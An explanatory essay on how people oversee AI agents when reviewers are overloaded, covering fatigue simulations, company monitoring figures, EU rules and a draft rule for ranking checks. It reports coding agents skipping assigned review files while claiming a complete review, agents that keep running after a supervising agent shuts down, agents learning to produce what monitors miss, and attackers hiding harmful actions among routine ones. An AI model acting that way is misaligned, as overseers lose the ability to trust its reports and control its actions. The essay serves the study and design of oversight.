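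Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, an agent read a patient's record, answered a question, such as whether the patient's kidneys had failed within 48 hours of a scan, and stated how confident it was. The researchers then looked for the cheapest rule for sending cases to a clinician that would make the agent and clinician together 76% reliable, and tested it on cases they had set aside.

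On its own, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet the target, GPT-5.4 would need a clinician to review 392 of every 1,000 audits, and Claude Sonnet 5 would need 296 reviewed. The number of reviews depends on how well an agent's doubtful cases match its wrong ones. If they match well, the clinician reads mostly cases that need correcting. A clinic with time for 300 reviews per 1,000 audits could meet the target with Claude Sonnet 5 but not with GPT-5.4.

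Chatrath and colleagues assumed the human reviewer's performance instead of measuring it. If real clinicians became less careful towards the end of a long list, as Anthropic's testers seem to have done, both agents would need more review than the study suggests, and extra review might not be enough.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates that decline. Turan labelled 125 agent actions by hand as safe, needing approval, or to be blocked, and an AI model gave them risk scores. Actions above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer, who caught every dangerous action until the number of reviews reached a set capacity. Each review beyond that lowered the chance of a catch by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

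| Reviews before fatigue | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Dangerous actions get through when too few actions are sent for review, and also when so many are sent that the reviewer tires and misses some of the dangerous ones. In all three rows, reviewing everything was worse than leaving out roughly a third of the actions.

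The simulation involved no human reviewers, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. He also chose the rate of decline, which affects the size of the effect. Anthropic's test offers some support for a decline, but not for Turan's assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect. Its testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

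The simulation also depends on someone deciding which actions are dangerous. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions in three roles. It labeled 45 of them safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic role. Human reviewers might agree with each other more or less than the three roles did. If a company sent the riskiest third of actions to a person, who defined the risk could matter as much as the size of that share.

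### When software decides what people see

At the companies that build the most advanced models, software already makes most of these choices. Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety firm Apollo Research collected the companies' published figures. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Other AI systems filter and summarise these, and people read about 50. OpenAI's figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding sessions reach a human reviewer.

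A person therefore reads about one flagged transcript in 2,000. Most of the flags are probably false alarms, so the small number isn't a problem in itself. But the filter now sets the priorities, and it is uncertain how well the last stages work. Anthropic did not test its summaries and human review extensively, and OpenAI has listed reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

The arrangement also has little room for a surge. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that all needed human review, reviewers handling 50 a week would take 100 weeks. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could speed up in an emergency. Delays matter more here than with approval requests, because the agent keeps running while its transcript awaits review. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but the run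 continued for another two and a half hours.

Transcripts can be worth reading. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents, and 72% of the runs contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those, none of the agents acted on it. But the model knew that every run had failed, whereas a reviewer would have to find the failures among many successes.

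AI reviewers also skip work. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In four out of five of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or didn't disclose that they had skipped files.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the trouble gets worse over time. The person who wants the work finished must also stop it if something looks wrong, and has to follow long records that appear faster than anyone can read. After enough routine approvals, people stop paying attention. They also lose the skill to judge the work because they no longer do it themselves. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in deliberate pauses and help people regain their grasp of the situation, and employers to rotate reviewers and preserve their skills.

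This is a position paper, so it gathers other people's findings and doesn't test the remedies. Passi also co-wrote the interview study, so the two works aren't fully independent. The evidence on fatigue fits the argument better than the evidence on lost skill, which comes largely from other kinds of automation and from people's own accounts. Anthropic starts from the same fatigue but draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that a program should answer the routine requests. The two positions are compatible if reviewers get fewer requests and use the time saved to read the important ones properly. If they use it to start more agents, Mitchell and colleagues' worry remains.

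### What the rules say about leaving a check out

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. Under Article 14, oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it, among other things, but the article doesn't rank these abilities or the checks that depend on them.

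Article 14 also doesn't allow an overseer to skip a check for lack of time. The FAA names workload as a reason not to give a service, but the article's three factors don't include it. A company could argue that a reviewer's workload belongs to the "context of use", or that a low-risk action never needed a check. It would have to argue this when it designed the oversight, because the wording gives no guidance to an overseer who is already behind. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that oversight rules in general barely address whether people can realistically meet them at each decision.

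The article sets one fixed check, for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some policing, migration and border control uses. This resembles the FAA's separation duty, which applies whatever the workload. The check covers only one narrow use, and the coding agents in the studies above would mostly fall outside the high-risk rules.

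These duties aren't yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them. Stand-alone high-risk systems must comply from 2 December 2027, and those built into products from 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report (2026), a blog on data protection law. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to explain how companies can comply, and its standards could cover overloaded reviewers in more detail than the law does.

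Australia's industry department commissioned *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which gives guidance on groups of agents that work together. It warns that oversight can become saturated faster than people can intervene. The framework sorts deployments into three tiers, according to whether one organisation governs all the agents, several share rules, or the agents meet on the open internet. Each organisation selects controls to match its tier. The tiers rank deployments by how much control the organisation has, so they don't help a reviewer with forty flags decide which one to open. The guidance is advice from a research institute and doesn't commit the government to anything.

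Anthropic's announcement of auto mode comes closest to ranking checks, although it ranks actions instead. Sending code or secrets to an outside destination is one of the actions the classifier should never approve, so a user who wants to do it must leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier blocks other actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, and lets the rest proceed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

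Anthropic openly lets users drop one check, the approval of individual routine actions, and names one that they should keep. It doesn't say in the announcement whether a user short of time should read the plan, the code or the test results first, although auto mode leaves the user to review all three.

Auto mode also returns Claude Code to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress. Like the FAA's rule on aircraft waiting on the runway, this fixed trigger doesn't depend on anyone judging their own workload. But the approval requests resume when the agent is in difficulty, and the person receiving them may have several other agents running and may not have been following this one.

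## Should rules for AI agents say which checks may be dropped first?

People who supervise AI agents already drop checks, usually with no rule about which to drop first. A company could write down an order in advance, as the FAA does for a controller's two highest duties. It could leave the choice to the reviewer, as the FAA does for nearly everything else. Or it could forbid reviewers to drop any check, and run fewer agents whenever they fall behind.

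### One reviewer's hour

An invented example makes the three easier to compare. A reviewer has 60 minutes for checking in each hour, and a group of agents produces this much work:

- 6 irreversible actions, such as payments and deletions, at 5 minutes each
- 20 code changes at 2 minutes each
- 30 summaries of finished work at 1 minute each

Checking all of it would take 100 minutes. Suppose that the agents go ahead with whatever the reviewer doesn't reach.

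| What the company does | Irreversible actions checked | Code changes checked | Summaries checked | What goes ahead unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads the hour evenly | 3.6 of 6, on average | 12 of 20 | 18 of 30 | 2.4 irreversible actions, 8 code changes, 12 summaries |
| Ranks the checks | 6 of 6 | 15 of 20 | 0 of 30 | 5 code changes, 30 summaries |
| Slows every agent to 60% | 3.6 of 3.6 | 12 of 12 | 18 of 18 | Nothing |

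The first and third rows have the same counts, but in the third the unchecked work never happens, so the company loses 40% of its agents' output. Ranking keeps the full output and covers every irreversible action, but nobody reads any summaries. A reviewer with full discretion could do as well as the second row, only as well as the first, or worse than either.

Ranking irreversible actions first isn't always the best use of the reviewer's time. In the 5 minutes it takes to check one, the reviewer could check two and a half code changes. If both kinds are equally likely to contain a fault, and the reviewer is equally likely to spot it, the irreversible action should be checked first only when a missed fault there does more than 2.5 times as much damage as one in a code change. Wrongly deleting a database easily does that much damage. But an email to a customer is also irreversible, and a clumsy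 one may do less harm than a flaw in the code that checks passwords.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common such actions are. In a sample of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, according to an AI model that classified them. At that rate, six irreversible actions an hour would mean about 750 actions an hour in total. A reviewer who had to approve every one would have less than 5 seconds for each, so software has to sort them. If the software wrongly marked 1% of the other 744 actions as irreversible, the reviewer would get about seven extra requests. At 5 minutes each, the top category alone would then take 67 minutes.

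A busier hour causes the same trouble even without mistakes. Checking 15 irreversible actions, the top category, takes 75 minutes, so three go unchecked. The ranking can't prevent this because it only puts work in order. The company then needs to limit intake to 12 of these actions an hour, but checking 12 takes the whole hour and leaves no time for code changes. A limit of 9 would leave 15 minutes, enough to check seven code changes.

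### Writing the order down

A written ranking lets someone decide before a busy period which checks to drop first. Experiments suggest that people with too many tasks drift toward whatever is easy or attention-grabbing. A pop-up request with an "approve" button is both, while a code change doesn't attract attention until the reviewer opens it.

Writing the order down also shows managers what they are giving up. In *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), Naito writes about patent offices, courts and academic journals that receive more AI-assisted submissions than they can review. He points out that an overloaded institution always rations its attention and can choose only whether to do so by stated rules or through delay and less thorough reading.

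Some proposals for agents already sort actions by risk. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lets an agent read low-risk material while software keeps a log, and sends medium-risk operations through automatic checks on a server. Payments, deletions, deployments, external messages and permission changes need fresh approval from the owner. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft took a similar view in a US government consultation, saying that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person.

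*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a middle level in which the agent notifies the user and allows perhaps 30 seconds to cancel. That wouldn't help the invented reviewer, who may be several minutes into a deletion request when the notice appears. The notice would expire unread, much as a traffic advisory is useless once the aircraft have passed. The book also suggests that software could learn the levels from the user's behaviour, so that an agent stops asking about web searches if the user always approves them. Claude Code's users approved 97% of requests, so software that learned from them might soon stop asking about nearly everything.

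These schemes settle whether a person sees an action. A reviewer with an hour left, twenty code changes to read and tomorrow's plans to approve still has to decide what to do first, and a ranking of checks would help. People would agree on the ranking more easily if its categories were concrete. In Turan's test, even the majority view of the three AI reviewing roles matched his own labels only 74% of the time. People are likely to argue less over whether an agent can undo an action than over whether the action is "risky".

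### Leaving it to the reviewer

The best reason to trust the reviewer is that a serious problem can turn up in a low-ranked category. Suppose one of the thirty summaries mentions that the agent "removed old backups to free space". The ranking puts that summary last, but a reviewer who glanced at it would drop everything else to read it. The FAA gives much the same reason for not ranking most of a controller's duties.

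Among the companies that build agents, Anthropic comes closest to this position. It argues that people can supervise effectively without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters, and that rules requiring approval of each action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its evidence comes from how Claude Code's users change with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by about 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which the user interrupts the agent rises from 5% to around 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

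Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively watching. Some probably are, but by Anthropic's own classification, the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing context or corrections (32%) and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). A user who interrupts because the agent is slow isn't necessarily checking its work. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more skilled from the start. The figures describe how users spend their attention and can't establish how many faults they catch.

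Agents can relieve the reviewer by stopping on their own when they are unsure. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting, and every stop adds an item to the reviewer's queue.

Reviewers need discretion over which checks to skip only when they are overloaded, and that is when they use it worst. Mitchell and colleagues note that people don't easily switch mid-task from quick, habitual judgement to slow, careful judgement. A reviewer who has been clicking through routine approvals would have to make that switch to decide well what to skip. Many reviewers also want the work finished because it is their own project. Controllers, by contrast, have years of training in which duties come first and no stake in which aircraft lands on time.

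### Running fewer agents

Nobody needs to rank checks if there is time for all of them. In *The Orchestration Tax is You* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani argues that one person can easily start many agents but has limited capacity to review their work. He borrows the computing idea of backpressure, in which a producer slows down to match its consumer, and would run only as many agents as one person can properly review. He puts that number in the low single digits for most people. He also advises reviewing several agents' work in one sitting, because getting reacquainted with each one separately wastes time. He bases these views on his own experience.

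However, he doesn't want people to check everything. He thinks machines should verify what they can, by running tests or producing screenshots, so that people can spend their time on judgement. For the invented reviewer, if tests cut the checking time for a code change from 2 minutes to 1, the whole hour's work would fall from 100 minutes to 80.

Naito argues for a limit more formally. Reviewers can do their job properly only if the number of items times the minutes each needs does not exceed the minutes available. Otherwise, some items go unread or each is read less carefully. He cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them less time for each application. They then searched less and granted more patents, which were on average less likely to be valid.

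Hiring a second person would give the invented team 120 minutes of staff time an hour for 100 minutes of work, but if the work grew by 30% a year, it would pass 120 minutes after about eight months. Naito shows that, at this growth rate, doubling an institution's capacity gives it only 2.6 more years, while halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left. He proposes keeping reviewers' hours fixed and carrying unfinished work over to the next period. This protects the quality of each review, but the queue keeps growing unless the institution also restricts what comes in.

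He wrote this for places where anyone can submit work, and he excludes those where the institution controls the volume or a machine can verify the output. A company that runs agents is outside that scope because it controls the volume, and machines can verify some of the output. It can apply a limit much more easily than a patent office can, because it starts the agents itself.

Slowing the agents enough for every check to be done reduces output, which people resist. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted automatic checks because fatigue from approval requests was pushing its engineers to bypass them altogether. If a company requires people to check everything but keeps the agents running at full speed, it may end up with no checking at all.

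Sending everything to a person also helps an attacker hide one harmful action among many routine ones. Turan simulated this with a reviewer who starts to tire after 25 reviews. When a guard program sent the reviewer 88% of routine actions, 50 routine actions from the attacker were enough to give the harmful one a 40% chance of approval. When it sent 26%, the reviewer stayed alert until the attacker had used about 100 routine actions. As in his other simulation, the results follow from his assumptions about fatigue, but they explain why a duty to check everything has to come with a limit on how much there is to check.

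### Air traffic control as a model

*Agentic Coding Needs an Air Traffic Control Shift Model* (2026), by the software consultant Stephan Schwab, proposes air traffic control as a model for supervising agents. Schwab compares a developer running three agents to a controller watching three radar screens, and he borrows controllers' shifts, breaks, paired duties and handoffs. For high-risk output he recommends one supervision window of about two hours a day, with two accountable people, a single subject and no interruptions. The pair write down unresolved risks before they finish. Outside the window, low-risk items go ahead and high-consequence output waits.

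*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses air traffic control as a worked example of how people could oversee AI tools inside a control room. It describes situations where oversight is impossible as "almost unheard of" there, and reports that many organisations have basic backup systems with just enough functions to land every aircraft safely. This description fits equipment failures better than sectors full of traffic, where controllers lose track of things fairly often. The backup is still worth copying. A company could decide in advance what its agents do when nobody can supervise them, such as saving their work, starting nothing new and waiting.

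Nobody seems to have proposed the FAA's duty priority itself as a model for reviewers, so no one has tested how well it would work for them.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A pilot who gets no traffic advisory can still look out of the window, and may have a collision avoidance system. When a reviewer skips a check, there may be nothing else to catch a mistake. Code changes usually have some protection, because automatic tests run on them and the old version still exists, but a payment to the wrong account may have none. A ranking for reviewers should therefore take account of what else would catch the mistake. If five of the twenty code changes touch parts of the program that no test covers, reviewers should check those before the other fifteen. Backups can also fail, as pilots' lookout did at Washington.

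The second difference favours the reviewer, because agents, unlike aircraft in flight, can stop. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats an agent's autonomy as a deliberate choice by its developer, separate from its capability. A developer can therefore make an agent wait. A controller has to deal with the most important task at once, but a reviewer can leave the most important request until the afternoon, as Schwab suggests, if software keeps the agent from acting in the meantime. The urgent checks are those on agents that are still running, such as investigating an alarm about one that may be copying data it shouldn't.

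Stopping agents isn't always simple. Reid and colleagues describe cases in which a supervising agent starts others and then shuts down, while the others keep running unseen. They recommend that shutting down an agent also stop every agent below it, and that each agent have a time limit as a backup. An agent that stops halfway through a thousand refunds may leave a mess that is harder to fix than if it had finished or never started. A few agents do work that can't wait, such as blocking fraudulent payments, and holding that work in a queue for approval would itself do harm.

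Postponed checks are also more useful in overseeing AI agents than in air traffic control, because a code change can still be checked the next day. Checking it gets harder over time if agents build other changes on top of it.

### A published list of what nobody reads

The most serious objection to a written ranking is that people can adapt to it. An aircraft doesn't change course because a controller has stopped watching it, but people who want to misuse an agent might change their behavior if a company's rules revealed which kinds of work go unread. Even people without bad intentions shift the burden to something a rule doesn't cover. Naito describes how, after the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection.

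Agents could shift in the same way without anyone intending it. If a company trains its agents on scores from its reviewers or monitoring software, the agents may learn to produce whatever the monitors miss. Reid and colleagues therefore advise companies to keep those scores out of training.

Checking a random sample from every category, including the lowest, is better than keeping the ranking secret, because staff who work with the agents every day soon learn which items come back with questions. Suppose the reviewer reads one in ten summaries from a category that otherwise goes unchecked, and somebody relies on that gap twenty times. The chance that at least one of those summaries is sampled is 88%. If the reviewer recognises the problem only one time in seven, roughly the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands, the chance of discovery falls to about 25%. Somebody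 who needs the gap only once will avoid the sample nine times out of ten. Random checks are therefore much weaker against a single act than against a habit, which is a good reason to keep single irreversible acts at the top of the ranking. In this example, the sample takes 3 minutes an hour, enough time to review one or two code changes.

Software can also check everything that people don't read, and it doesn't tire. Anthropic had Apollo Research attack auto mode's classifier, then strengthened it, and its miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. That is a good rate for a check that covers every action, but the classifier still misses some attacks, and Apollo's may differ from what others would try. With both measures in place, an outsider can learn from a published ranking only which items a person is less likely to read.

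### A draft rule

No single position covers the whole problem. The ranking fails when the top category overflows, discretion fails when the reviewer is tired, and slowing every agent gives up output for the sake of summaries that few people would miss. A rule could combine the useful parts:

1. No agent carries out an action on the company's irreversible list until a named person has approved it. Reviewers answer alarms about running agents before anything else.
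2. Reviewers check code changes and then summaries whenever they have time. They may change this order if they record a reason. They always read a random tenth of the summaries.
3. When the waiting work would take one person more than an hour, software stops admitting new tasks.
4. Software records every check that nobody made, with the length of the queue at that moment.
5. Unchecked work carries a label that says so, and anyone who uses it can see the label.
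6. Unchecked code changes don't reach customers. Unread summaries lapse after a week.

The first clause holds only if software enforces it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise recommends that an agent pause before a consequential action and resume only on an explicit, recorded decision. Luo and Leon-Garcia would write such pauses into the application's specification, so that the surrounding software imposes them instead of relying on the agent's restraint. With these pauses enforced, a neglected request at worst leaves the agent idle, however busy the reviewer is. No comparable software enforces a controller's duty to separate aircraft.

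The second clause treats the lower-priority checks as services in the FAA's sense, required whenever workload permits. It lets the reviewer read the summary about the backups first. Writing down a reason takes a few seconds and discourages reviewers from changing the order just to clear the easy items.

The third sets the trigger, and someone other than the reviewer should choose the number. In the example, the reviewer spends 30 minutes of each hour on irreversible actions, 3 on the sample and 27 on code, which covers thirteen or fourteen of the twenty changes. The rest add about 13 minutes of work to the queue each hour, so the limit would apply between four and five hours into the shift, if unread summaries don't count. Reid and colleagues propose a maximum load for each reviewer and each level of risk, above which the company slows the system down, pauses low-priority agents or adds reviewers.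 They would also track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each one, and how many deliberately planted errors they catch. The planted errors are the most useful measure, because a tired reviewer can keep the queue short by approving everything. A developer who works alone has to set the limit before starting the agents, since nobody else can do it later.

Software can easily log every check an agent skips, which would give companies a count of omissions on uneventful days. Air traffic control has no such count. After a few months, a company could compare the faults later found in checked and unchecked code changes of similar size, and reorder its ranking of checks if the results differed from what it expected.

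Giving notice is also easier for software. A British controller who reduces a service has to use radio time to say so, whereas software can label a code change instantly. But people may stop noticing the labels. Under the plain ranking in the example, 35 of the 56 items each hour would carry one. It may be better to label only what somebody else will rely on, and to tell customers directly when an unchecked action has affected them.

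The last clause is needed because reviewers cannot catch up with everything. Over an eight-hour day, the invented agents produce 320 minutes more checking than the reviewer can do. The reviewer could not keep a promise to read all of it later, so the rule requires later reading only for code and makes clear that most of the summaries will go unread. Reviewers would clear the waiting code while the limit keeps new tasks out.

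A regulator could require each company to have a list of irreversible actions, an intake limit and a record of skipped checks, and to show them to an inspector. The regulator couldn't sensibly write the list itself, because the actions that can't be undone differ between a hospital and a games studio. Where the EU's rules on human oversight apply, a company would also have to justify every check it lets people skip.
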